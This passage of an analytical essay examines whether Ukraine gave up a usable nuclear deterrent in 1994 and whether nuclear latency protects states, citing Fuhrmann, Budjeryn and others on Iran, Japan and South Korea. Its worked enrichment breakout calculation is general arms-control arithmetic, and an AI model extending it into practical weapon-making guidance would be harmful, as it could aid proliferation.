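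## Did Ukraine give up a usable deterrent in 1994?

Ukraine left the Soviet Union in 1991 without a war. It had thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, but no means of launching the missiles it had inherited. By June 1996 it had sent all the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, money and promises about its security. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in 2022, and many Ukrainians now think their country should have kept the weapons.

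### The inherited arsenal

The strategic weapons, built to reach the United States, included 176 missiles in underground silos. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, count 130 SS-19 missiles with six warheads each and 46 SS-24s with ten, or 1,240 warheads. Ukraine also had 44 long-range bombers and 2,883 tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and are less powerful. Counts of the bombers' weapons vary from about 400 to more than 1,000. By any of these counts, only Russia and the United States had larger arsenals.

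Ukraine's Foreign Ministry claimed in December 1992 that the country was an equal heir to the Soviet Union and therefore owned the nuclear weapons on its soil. Russia replied that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises only five nuclear powers and bars every other member from having nuclear weapons. American officials avoided the argument over ownership but agreed that Ukraine had a right to the commercial value of the uranium in the warheads.

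Ukrainian soldiers guarded the warheads. The historian Mariana Budjeryn had written in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022), the most detailed account of the disarmament, that Moscow still ran three central storage sites. In a discussion of the book with her in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), Steven Pifer, an American diplomat in the negotiations, recalled that both Ukrainian officials and retired Russian officers had told him Ukrainians had sole custody. Budjeryn accepted the correction, citing a Ukrainian commander's memoir that dates the transfer of the sites to 1992.

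Ukraine had custody of the weapons but could not launch them. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and code that could authorise a strike. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, wanted a "blocking button" to stop Moscow from firing missiles from Ukrainian soil, but experts told him nobody could install one without Russia's help. He and General Volodymyr Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, instead shared a spoken code. Mikhtyuk was not to carry out an order from Moscow unless Kravchuk gave him the code, so Ukraine could prevent a launch if Mikhtyuk stayed loyal.

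The tactical weapons might have been easier to use, because some may have lacked coded locks. Kravchuk stopped their transfer to Russia in February 1992, during a dispute over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Russian officials warned that the remaining weapons "may be destroyed at their current locations". The transfers resumed in April, and the last tactical weapons had left by May.

### What independent control would have taken

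Estimates from 1993 suggest that Ukraine would have needed six to eighteen months to gain control of launches. Its industry had relevant experience, since one factory had built the SS-24 missiles and others had made devices that blocked unauthorised launches and guidance systems for a different missile. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command whom Sinovets and Budjeryn cite, thought it would be easiest to give the SS-24s new guidance and blocking systems.

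But the SS-24 could not hit anything closer than 2,700 kilometres. It could have threatened Novosibirsk, in Siberia, but not Moscow. The SS-19 could have reached Moscow, but Ukraine did not make it, its fuel was highly toxic, and its service life would end in 1998.

The bombers offered a quicker route to a usable deterrent. Their weapons were stored about a mile from the runways, apparently held by the Ukrainian air force, and Blair dismissed the coded locks on the cruise missiles as "just gimmicks designed to buy time". He judged that a makeshift deterrent would cost relatively little at first. But bombers parked at known airfields would have been easy targets for a surprise attack.

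Keeping a deterrent for decades would have been much harder. Ukraine mined uranium but had no plants to enrich it, separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, or make warheads. It also lacked early-warning satellites and a missile test site. In 1993 its space agency estimated that new guidance systems, an enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion. The Foreign Ministry expected the warheads to wear out in five to ten years, after which reworking the material in them would cost another $400–500 million a year.

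A Ukrainian study from the same year, described in War on the Rocks, found that the country could start enriching uranium in five to seven years. Ukraine might therefore have made its first replacement warheads just before the old ones expired, but only if it found the money during a deep economic slump and nobody interfered. Russia also supplied the fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, which provided about 30 percent of the country's energy. It could have withheld that fuel, as Moscow had withheld oil and gas from Lithuania in 1990.

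Sinovets and Budjeryn point out that India, Pakistan and North Korea built bombs from weaker starting positions. They argue that Ukraine mainly lacked the desire for a deterrent. Kravchuk later told Budjeryn that his government had never seriously considered taking independent control of the weapons. But Sinovets, citing her own interview with him, believes he was interested in exploring the idea in early 1992.

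Many Ukrainian leaders saw the weapons as an obstacle to leaving the Soviet Union. In July 1990, more than a year before independence, Ukraine's parliament declared that the country would become nuclear-free. Volodymyr Vassylenko, the diplomat who drafted the clause, explained that a Ukrainian nuclear force would always depend on Russian technology and control systems, so "by being a nuclear power we could not have full independence". Keeping the missiles would have left part of the Soviet command on Ukraine's territory, whereas Slovenia's local commanders had answered to Slovenia.

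### Mearsheimer and Miller

In the summer of 1993 the journal *Foreign Affairs* published two opposing articles on whether Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer (1993) argued in *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* that Russia was about three times as powerful as Ukraine, so a Ukrainian army would eventually lose to it. He also expected no Western country to make a serious promise to defend Ukraine. He concluded that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way to deter a Russian attack.

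To show that such a force could survive, Mearsheimer imagined a surprise attack that destroyed every Ukrainian bomber and 90 percent of the missiles, leaving 18 missiles with 128 warheads. If only a tenth of those warheads got through, 13 would hit Russian cities. The calculation assumes that Ukraine could fire its missiles, which it could not yet do. It also includes five SS-24s, which could not hit European Russia. Without them, about eight warheads would get through, which would still be a catastrophe for Russia.

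The most dangerous period would have been the months before Ukraine gained control. Russia would have faced a large and rapid shift in power, which in Fearon's model gives a state a reason to attack early. Mearsheimer accepted that Russia would consider a preventive attack, but thought it would hold back because Ukraine had a large conventional army, fallout from an attack would drift into Russia, and Russian leaders could never rule out nuclear retaliation. He recommended that Ukraine build up its capability "gradually and quietly". That might have provoked Russia less, but it would also have given Russia more time to attack.

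*The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, by the Harvard scholar Steven Miller, disputed claims that the weapons would bring peace to the region or make Ukraine safer. Miller thought that if Ukraine kept them, its relations with Russia would worsen, it would lose Western support, and the resulting force might be unsafe and vulnerable to attack. After a campaign group gave members of Ukraine's parliament translations of his article and Mearsheimer's case for keeping the weapons, the members asked for 70 more copies of Mearsheimer's and none of Miller's.

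Mearsheimer was right that Russia might try to reconquer Ukraine and that the West would not promise to fight for it, but wrong that Ukraine would keep its nuclear weapons whatever other countries did. About six months after his article appeared, Ukraine agreed to give them up. Budjeryn thinks Ukraine had little chance of getting an exception to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge (quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*).

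### The bargain

Ukraine did use the weapons to bargain. In November 1993 its parliament approved an earlier Soviet–American arms treaty but agreed to give up only 42 percent of the warheads and 36 percent of the missiles. It made full disarmament conditional on security guarantees and payment. The United States and Russia rejected these terms, and the three countries negotiated a new deal.

In the *Trilateral Statement* (1994), which the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States signed in Moscow on 14 January, Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia for dismantling. It had to send at least 200 in the first ten months and the rest within 28½ months, according to the National Security Archive's record of the presidents' meeting. In return for the uranium in the warheads, Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian power stations, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched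 uranium within ten months. Ukraine also received relief from its oil and gas debts to Russia. The United States would help pay to destroy the missiles, silos and bombers.

Ukraine gave up its warheads in stages as fuel arrived, so neither side had to trust the other for long. The security promises lacked this protection because they would matter most after Ukraine had disarmed, when it would have no warheads left to withhold if Russia broke them. Walter found the same commitment problem in civil wars, though Ukraine kept a large army.

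On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994). The three countries promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to "refrain from the threat or use of force" against it, and to avoid economic coercion. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine unless it joined a nuclear power in attacking them or their allies, to consult if questions arose about these commitments, and to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used".

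None of these clauses required anyone to defend Ukraine, so no signatory was an outside guarantor in Walter's sense. Britain and the United States promised not to attack Ukraine themselves, but did not promise to stop Russia from doing so. Russia could also veto any action by the Security Council, and in February 2022 it vetoed a resolution condemning its invasion.

American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text of the memorandum because they used "guarantees" for promises to defend allies, such as the members of NATO. The Ukrainian and Russian texts, which are equally authentic, use a word that normally means guarantees. Many Ukrainians still call the promises guarantees. *Ukraine Once Held 1,900 Nuclear Warheads* (Khomenko, 2025) marks the anniversary of the signing as 31 years since the guarantees failed. Daryl Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, calls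 the memorandum a political document without an enforcement mechanism. Ukraine registered it with the UN as an international agreement in October 2014, after losing Crimea, but registration did not create a duty to defend Ukraine.

### Would keeping the weapons have prevented the invasions?

Russia might have attacked in the 1990s if Ukraine had tried to seize control of the missiles. Russian officials had already threatened to destroy the tactical weapons where they stood. But the Russian army was in poor condition, as its disastrous attack on Grozny, the Chechen capital, showed at the end of 1994. Attacking nuclear silos near Russia's own border would also have been extremely risky. Economic pressure was much more likely, because Russia controlled Ukraine's supply of reactor fuel and the United States also wanted Ukraine to disarm.

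Pifer lists what Ukraine would have lost by keeping the weapons, including partnerships with the United States and NATO, large amounts of Western aid, and support for cheap loans from the International Monetary Fund. Budjeryn argues that Ukraine "would not be the same country it is today but with nuclear weapons". It might have been poorer and more dependent on Russia, and so easier to coerce in other ways.

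Ukraine might also have kept the weapons without controlling them. Ukraine's former chief of staff said that as late as 1994 a Russian deputy defence minister offered to leave the missiles in place under Russian operational control. Volodymyr Tolubko, a general and member of parliament who wanted to keep a deterrent, thought Ukraine could afford one only in cooperation with Russia, and worried more about an American attack than a Russian one. Missiles under Russian control would have been useless against Moscow. Ukraine's Foreign Ministry blocked the idea because it would have required a close military alliance with Russia.

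Even if Ukraine had overcome these difficulties and had its own working arsenal in 2014, a threat to destroy Moscow over Crimea would have been hard to believe. Russian soldiers without insignia took Crimea in about three weeks and killed very few people, and Russia could have destroyed Ukraine in return for a nuclear strike. Schelling had the same doubt about a world authority's threats. Nuclear powers have also lost territory without using their nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Ukraine occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

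In February 2022, Russian forces headed for Kyiv to overthrow the government. Leaders about to lose their country might well use a nuclear weapon, and Russia could not have safely assumed otherwise. A secure Ukrainian arsenal would therefore have been more likely to deter this invasion than to deter the seizure of Crimea. But the arsenal might also have made Russia more afraid of Ukraine and led it to attack earlier, or tempted a Ukrainian government to take greater risks. The case for keeping the weapons depends on assuming that the arsenal would have survived for thirty years and that little else about the two countries would have changed.

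Russia's nuclear weapons clearly helped it in the war. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops, largely because of the risk of nuclear war. Budjeryn told Euromaidan Press that fear of a Russian nuclear strike also delayed Western weapons deliveries, and that Ukraine lost opportunities on the battlefield and many lives as a result. But Russia's nuclear weapons did not make Ukraine's army surrender. It drove the Russians back from Kyiv within six weeks using only conventional forces.

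Some of the equipment Ukraine gave up might have been useful without nuclear warheads. In the early 1990s a few members of parliament wanted to put conventional warheads on the SS-24s, and Stanislav Konyukhov, who headed the design bureau that developed the missiles, proposed gradually replacing them with precision weapons. Ukraine instead destroyed its missiles or transferred them to Russia. It also gave Russia several Tu-160 bombers in return for debt relief, and Russia has since used bombers of that type to launch missiles at Ukraine.

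### Guarantees and nuclear arms since 2014

Within weeks of the seizure of Crimea, a group of centrist members of parliament proposed leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in July 2014 a right-wing party introduced a bill to restore Ukraine's nuclear status. Neither proposal became law. By the end of that year, 49 percent of Ukrainians supported restoring nuclear status, compared with a previous high of 33 percent in 1994.

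In Munich on 19 February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had asked three times for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum without getting them. If a fourth request failed, he said, Ukraine would have every right to doubt the whole settlement of 1994. Russia invaded five days later. Bill Clinton, who had signed the memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he felt a personal stake in the war because he had persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons, and that no Ukrainians believed Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept them.

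*Should Ukraine Have Kept Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American diplomats' association AFSA, finds that few outside experts fully endorse the idea that Ukraine should have kept its arsenal. Pifer thinks the outcome might have been different if Ukraine's leaders had seriously expected a Russian invasion, but Budjeryn found no widespread fear of a major war in the early 1990s.

In October 2024 Zelensky recalled telling Donald Trump that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance such as NATO. He clarified the same day that Ukraine was not building a bomb and had chosen NATO. A month later, a Ukrainian analyst's paper suggested that the country could make a crude bomb from reactor plutonium within months, and the Foreign Ministry replied that Ukraine had no plans to do so. On the memorandum's thirtieth anniversary that December, the ministry called the document a monument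 to short-sightedness and asked for NATO membership instead of further assurances.

The United States continued to oppose NATO membership for Ukraine. An American peace plan of November 2025 would have kept Ukraine out of NATO, required it to remain non-nuclear and limited its army to 600,000 people, in return for security guarantees. In December, Zelensky offered to drop Ukraine's bid to join NATO if the United States and European countries gave it legally binding security guarantees. Britain and France declared in January 2026 that they intended to send troops to Ukraine after a ceasefire. A promise backed by troops already in Ukraine would be more believable than the 1994 memorandum, because an attack could kill British or French soldiers and draw their governments into the war.

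### Libya and South Africa

Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced in December 2003 that he would give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Libya had bought centrifuges and a bomb design but had made no bomb material. The United States flew much of the equipment to Tennessee, and Western governments restored normal relations. In 2011 an uprising began, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces. Rebels killed him that October. North Korea's government cited the bombing as a reason to keep its own weapons.

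A finished Libyan bomb might have discouraged the air campaign, but it would have done little to stop the uprising. Libya probably would not have had one by 2011 anyway, because it had assembled few of its centrifuges and lacked enough skilled staff. Gaddafi gave up a weak programme in return for several years of trade and diplomatic acceptance, though keeping it might have made other governments more cautious.

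South Africa gave up a real arsenal and nobody attacked it. It had built six bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided in 1989 to end the programme. It dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and revealed their existence in 1993. No neighbour wanted to conquer the country, and the threats that had led it to build the bombs were disappearing. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government was about to negotiate an end to apartheid.

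Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet weapons in the 1990s, with assurances much like Ukraine's, and Russia has not invaded it. Disarmament did not by itself bring an attack in these cases. Russia seized Crimea eighteen years after Ukraine's last warheads left, and the bombing of Libya came about seven years after it disarmed. In the model, giving up the weapons could lower *C*, the attacker's losses, but an attack also required a high enough *V*, the value the attacker placed on controlling the country or removing its government. Russia's interest in Crimea was already clear in May 1992, when its parliament declared the peninsula's transfer to Ukraine illegal.

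South Africa also kept more than Ukraine did. After dismantling its nuclear weapons, it kept about 220 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for several new bombs, and later resisted American requests to give it up.

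## Does being able to build a nuclear weapon protect a state that has none?

South Africa's leftover uranium gave it a short route back to the bomb, a route Ukraine never had. Some governments have treated such a route as a defence in itself. In 1977 Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, but no bomb. That March a Yugoslav general, Ivan Kukoč, warned other countries that Yugoslavia would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. He added that whether it started making one depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

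If a state can deter others by threatening to build a nuclear weapon, a member of a global authority could hand over its weapons and still be hard to coerce. No state has yet tried to leave a global authority, so the evidence comes from states that faced rivals. Political scientists disagree about what that evidence shows.

### From uranium to a bomb

A nuclear weapon takes fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium), a working design and a means of delivery. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, describes getting the material as by far the hardest step. Countries have needed an average of six years to show that they could enrich uranium or separate plutonium, and ten to produce significant amounts. Eighteen countries tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and only seven succeeded. Iran took 21 years to get a large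 centrifuge plant.

Once a state has an enrichment plant, analysts estimate its breakout time by dividing the enrichment work still to be done by the plant's yearly capacity, both measured in separative work units. In a worked example, a plant can do 5,000 units a year, and one bomb needs 25 kilograms of uranium that is 90 percent uranium-235. Starting from natural uranium, which is 0.7 percent uranium-235, the work takes about 4,800 units, or almost a year. Starting from power-station fuel at 3.5 percent, it takes about 1,350 units, or a little over three months. Starting from uranium at 60 percent, it takes about 56 units, or four days. The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the operators leave in the waste, but most of the work always comes early, when there is the most unwanted uranium to remove. A state can therefore cut its breakout time from a year to a few days by stockpiling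 partly enriched uranium, without adding centrifuges.

The state must still turn the material into a weapon. If that takes eight months, a state with uranium enriched to 60 percent is about eight months from a bomb, unless it has done some of the work in advance. Fitting a warhead to a missile takes longer than making a crude device. Outsiders can estimate enrichment fairly well from inspectors' reports, but design work needs only small workshops and is much easier to hide.

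### Latency with and without intent

A state can have this capability without wanting a bomb. The Netherlands, for example, enriches uranium to sell to power companies. Hedging, by contrast, is a choice, which Levite defines as keeping the ability to build a bomb within a few weeks to a few years. Vipin Narang, another scholar of nuclear strategy, later divided hedgers by how far their leaders had gone. *Technical hedgers* develop the technology without much thought about arming. *Insurance hedgers*, such as Japan and West Germany, prepare to arm if an ally abandons them. *Hard hedgers* do much of the work on a weapon but stop short of building an arsenal, as India did for years.

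The ability to build a nuclear weapon can deter only rivals who think about it, and a state's intent affects whether they do. Fuhrmann compares Belgium and Argentina in the early 1980s. Belgium might have built a bomb first if the two had raced, but it had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and there is no sign that other governments worried about a Belgian weapon. They did worry about Argentina, which was working on enrichment.

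Of the 32 latent states that Whitlark and Mehta count, ten built nuclear weapons and another 17 had a weapons programme at some point. Only Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain never had one. Spain's place on this list is open to dispute, because in 1973 its government shared a study with the US Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, showing that it could build a bomb quickly. Fuhrmann (2025), who recounts this in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, interprets it as a demand for more American protection.

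### How latency might deter

*Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann, 2024) argues that a nuclear programme without weapons can protect a state, but that the strategy is risky. The state can threaten to build a bomb if attacked, which rivals may want to prevent even if the state never uses it. It can also threaten to build a bomb and use it in the same war, or leave rivals unsure whether it already has one.

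Iraq tried to carry out the second of these threats. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash programme to make a bomb by April 1991. The American commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, feared that Iraq might already have one, but the coalition attacked anyway and had freed Kuwait by the end of February 1991.

The Iraqi case shows that delay is the first difficulty in Fuhrmann's theory. An attacker may win the war or destroy the programme before the bomb is ready, and it may care less about harm that is months or years away. Fuhrmann's remedy is a working enrichment or reprocessing plant that rivals know about. Such a plant shortens the wait and, because it is expensive and attracts foreign pressure, suggests that the government is serious.

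The threat may also be hard to believe, because building a bomb can bring sanctions, drive away allies and consume a large part of a state's budget. It becomes believable only when the state has a great deal to lose. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, for example, nobody would have expected Japan to build a bomb in response.

Finally, the programme may frighten a rival into attacking first or building its own bomb. Fuhrmann's answer is that the state should accept inspections, avoid work that only a weapon would need, and persuade others that it will stay unarmed if they leave it alone. A threat to build a bomb can deter a rival only if the rival believes that not attacking will prevent the bomb. But this restraint also carries a risk, because a rival that is certain the state has no bomb knows it has time to attack.

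A member leaving a global authority would probably have enough at stake for others to believe its threat to build a nuclear weapon, at least if the authority planned to occupy it or remove its government. It would have more trouble convincing them that it would otherwise hold back, because leaving a body that exists to prevent nuclear weapons would make them suspect that it wanted one, even if it was leaving over taxes or a disputed election.

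An invader could also overthrow a state's government before the state finished a bomb. In a lecture on the book, Fuhrmann (2024) said that a state facing a rapid invasion, like the American one in Iraq in 2003, would probably need to be within days of a bomb for latency to help. The member in the worked example still has eight months of weapon design to do, so its 60 percent uranium would give it little protection.

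### The statistical evidence

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had built enrichment or reprocessing plants between 1939 and 2012. Among pairs of states between 1945 and 2000, a latent state was nearly 40 percent less likely than a similar non-latent state to be the target of a militarised dispute, which can range from a threat or show of force to war. Latent states also started disputes more often, but that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for active weapons programmes.

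Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". They found no significant evidence that latent states suffered fewer violent disputes, and found that the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. The two studies count different disputes, so latency may discourage minor confrontations but do little against serious attacks, though the studies also differ in design. Protection from serious attacks would matter much more to a member trying to leave an authority.

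Fuhrmann later argued that both results mixed two kinds of latent state. His newer data cover about 250 sites in 33 countries and separate restrained programmes from those racing to a bomb. He counts a programme as unrestrained if leaders have decided to build the bomb, have made it a high national priority with broad support at home, and do not intend to turn back. The statistical chapter of his book, *Reaping Rewards* (2024), tests the effect of latency on fatal disputes, international crises, foreign-policy preferences and the number of American troops that allies host.

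In his lecture, Fuhrmann used United Nations votes from 1946 to 2010 to measure how far pairs of rivals agreed on foreign policy. When one rival became latent and showed restraint, their agreement rose by 8 to 12 percent over at least the next six years. When one rival was racing to build a bomb, their agreement fell by 10 to 32 percent. He also reported, without giving figures, that restrained latent states had fewer crises, that those allied with the United States eventually received more American troops, and that the rivals of restrained latent states were less likely to build bombs. States racing to build a bomb faced a significant risk of preventive attack.

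The voting result does not show that latency stops an invasion, since two governments can vote alike and still fight over a border. Fuhrmann also notes a weakness in his measure of restraint. It records what each latent state was doing, but deterrence depends on what its rivals thought it was doing, and officials in the same government often disagreed about that. He therefore regards the statistics as secondary to his case studies.

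### States that choose latency are different

All these studies face a further problem, because governments do not acquire enrichment plants at random. Whitlark and Mehta find that lasting rivalries, alliances and wealth make a state more likely to become latent, while its energy needs generally do not. Rivalry also makes a state more likely to be attacked, whatever technology it has, so rivalry could hide a real deterrent effect. Wealth and alliances could instead make latency look more protective than it is.

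A hypothetical example shows how large this second effect could be. Suppose ten rich states with strong allies each have a 1 percent chance of being attacked in any year, twenty poorer states without allies each have a 3 percent chance, and latency changes neither figure. If eight of the rich states and two of the poorer ones build enrichment plants, the average risk is 1.4 percent for the latent states and 2.8 percent for the rest, so latency appears to halve the risk.

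Fuhrmann tries to account for this by comparing how relations change after a state becomes latent with how they change over the same period for similar states that do not. This removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as a long-standing alliance, but not the effect of something else that changes when the state becomes latent. A government that starts enriching uranium in the year it signs a defence treaty may be safer because of the treaty.

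Successful attacks can also distort the data. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, before the reactor started up and before Syria had a plant to separate plutonium from its fuel. Syria therefore never became latent by the usual definition. If rivals stop the most alarming programmes early, the states that reach latency will tend to be those that others were less willing to attack.

### Bargaining with a bomb that does not exist

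In *Leveraging Latency* (2023), Tristan Volpe, a scholar of nuclear strategy, studies whether latency can win concessions as well as prevent attacks. He finds that some states won concessions from superpowers by threatening to build nuclear weapons, but that many others failed. His evidence comes from the history of particular negotiations.

Volpe argues that a state needs enough technology to make its threat to build a weapon believable, but not so much that others stop believing it will accept a deal. North Korea's threat succeeded in 1994, when it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for a US promise of fuel oil and help in getting two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb four years later.

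Fuhrmann disagrees with Volpe about how close to a bomb a state should get. He thinks being closer is better for deterrence, provided the state can still reassure others. They may disagree partly because they study different aims. A state that wants to prevent an attack needs to be able to respond quickly, whereas one that wants something in return for giving up its programme needs the other side to believe it will stop.

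Latent states that make no threats may also be rewarded. In research with Eleonora Mattiacci, Whitlark and Mehta found that the United States was more likely to offer cooperation to latent states whose programmes were in the open. They suggest it may do so to discourage those states from going further.

### When latency invites attack

Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which countries seriously considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants. Shifts in power are most likely to provoke such attacks when they carry a state across an important military threshold. In *Preventive War*, Levy calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example.

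Powell's version of Fearon's argument implies, as a rough rule, that a rival will attack if it would lose more power by waiting than the two sides together would lose by fighting. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 in a war. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning now, so war is worth 60 to it. If the other state gets a bomb, the stronger state's chance falls to 40 percent. The newly armed state could then expect 50 from a war and would accept no less in a settlement, leaving at most 50 for its rival. The stronger state does better by fighting now, because the bomb would reduce its expected gain from war by 30, more than the 20 the two sides would save by avoiding war. It would not believe a promise from the other state to ask for less once armed. If the bomb reduced the stronger state's chance of winning only to 55 percent, it could still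 get up to 65 from a later settlement, so it would wait.

The rival may also be unsure whether the state will build a bomb at all. Debs and Monteiro link this kind of uncertainty to the invasion of Iraq. In the example, peace is worth up to 80 to the rival if the state stays unarmed. The rival should then attack only if it thinks the chance of a bomb is above two-thirds. But if an air strike would settle the dispute as completely as a war, and each side would lose only 2 from it, the rival should strike if it thinks the chance is above about 13 percent.

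A state that could build a nuclear weapon but has none can try to discourage an attack by showing restraint, so that it seems less likely to build a bomb, or by making its plants harder to destroy. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* gives several examples of how plants can be protected. Brazil's plants and reactors are spread over four Brazilian states. Iran put its enrichment plant at Fordow about 300 feet under a mountain. An attacker may also hesitate to bomb a working reactor because of the radiation it could release. But a buried plant can look like part of a weapons programme, so these measures may also make a state seem more likely to build a bomb.

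### Iran

Iran's leaders openly hoped that enrichment would protect them. In 2005 the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said that once Iran had mastered making nuclear fuel, its neighbours would see that attacking it was "foolhardy". A 2015 agreement with the United States and five other powers limited Iran's enrichment in return for sanctions relief. President Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018, and Iran gradually went far beyond the agreed limits.

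By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. In the worked example, one bomb takes about 44 kilograms of such uranium, so Iran had enough for ten, though it would still have had to make the weapons. American intelligence agencies had reported in March that Iran was not building one, while Israel's government argued that it was getting dangerously close.

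In April 2025, Fuhrmann judged that Iran had the right technology for a latent deterrent but had failed to convince American and Israeli officials of its restraint. Because those officials expected Iran to build a bomb anyway, threatening to build one if attacked would do little to deter them. Iran might still deter them if they believed that part of its nuclear programme would survive a first strike. Fuhrmann thought this might be easier to achieve than it seemed, since Iran could move and hide its centrifuges and uranium.

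Israel attacked on 13 June, bombing nuclear sites and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American bombers struck Fordow and two other sites, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel but had no nuclear bomb to retaliate with. Israel had also made an attack less risky in 2024 by badly damaging Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah, whose rockets in Lebanon had long helped protect Iran.

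After the strikes, Iran restricted inspections, some of its politicians called for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was. This uncertainty did not deter the United States and Israel from starting a larger war on 28 February 2026, and they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Their stated reasons included Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its support for armed groups abroad.

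Latency failed to prevent either war, and in 2025 it was the main reason for the attack. Iran's enriched uranium raised what the attackers expected to gain by using force (*V*) by more than it raised what they expected to lose (*C*). Iran's programme may still have delayed an attack. The world learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Israel and the United States didn't bomb it until 23 years later. They may have waited because they feared that an attack would push Iran into building a bomb, but they also had to consider Hezbollah's rockets and could try sanctions, sabotage and negotiation first.

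In *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (August 2026), Fuhrmann kept the same three conditions for success and still thought Germany, the Netherlands and Japan were especially well placed. The wars are consistent with his theory, which he had applied to Iran before the first one began. But the theory would be hard to disprove if scholars took every attack as proof that reassurance had failed. They need evidence of what the attacker believed beforehand, and Israeli and American officials disagreed about Iran's intentions.

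The wars also give some support to Volpe's view. Iran's growing stock of 60 percent uranium shortened its breakout time and made its assurances harder to believe. Japan has been close to a bomb for decades without causing nearly as much alarm, so closeness alone does not explain why Iran was attacked.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan keeps about 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory. At eight kilograms per bomb, that is enough for more than a thousand. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make a crude weapon within a year, and other estimates run from under six months to two years. Japan accepts inspections and says it wants the plutonium for power-station fuel. Some of its leaders also value the capability for defence. A former defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, spoke of its "very great defensive deterrent functions".

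The United States has also used Japan's ability to build nuclear weapons to put pressure on China. As vice-president, Joe Biden told China's leader, Xi Jinping, that Japan could build them "virtually overnight" if China did not help to restrain North Korea.

It is hard to tell how much of Japan's safety comes from its ability to build a nuclear weapon, because the United States has promised to defend it and stations tens of thousands of troops there. Bombing Japan's plutonium plants would risk war with a nuclear power. The alliance also gives Japan less need for its own bomb, which makes it easier for other states to believe that Japan won't build one. Iran had no comparable ally, and a state leaving a global authority might not have one either, especially if the great powers ran the authority.

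South Korea is further from a bomb, because it has done only laboratory-scale work on enrichment and reprocessing. In the 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The American ambassador, Richard Sneider, wanted to warn the South Korean government that going ahead would affect its whole relationship with the United States, including military aid. South Korea gave up the purchase in 1976. Because South Korea depended on the United States for protection, the United States was able to stop it from gaining the ability to build a bomb without resorting to force.

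That dependence has also given South Korea some leverage. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. Three months later the United States agreed to consult it more closely on nuclear planning and to send a nuclear-armed submarine to visit. In return, South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. About three-quarters of South Koreans polled in 2025 wanted their country to have its own bomb.

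In November 2025 the Trump administration went further and said it would support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Full-scale enrichment and reprocessing plants would take years to build, but they would give South Korea the main thing Fuhrmann thinks its latent deterrent lacks. They could also weaken its bargaining position in one respect. South Korea's threat to arm has influenced the United States because American governments have opposed a South Korean bomb, and the threat would lose that influence if a future president no longer opposed one.

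## What may a state keep when it withdraws from the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

Iran built its enrichment plants while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty lets members without nuclear weapons develop much of the technology that a weapon needs, and it also lets them leave, so a member can gain latent capability under the treaty's rules and then withdraw with it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb less than four years later. The NPT is far weaker than a global authority would be, because the IAEA can inspect a plant but cannot close it, and only the UN Security Council can order sanctions or force.

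### Articles IV and X

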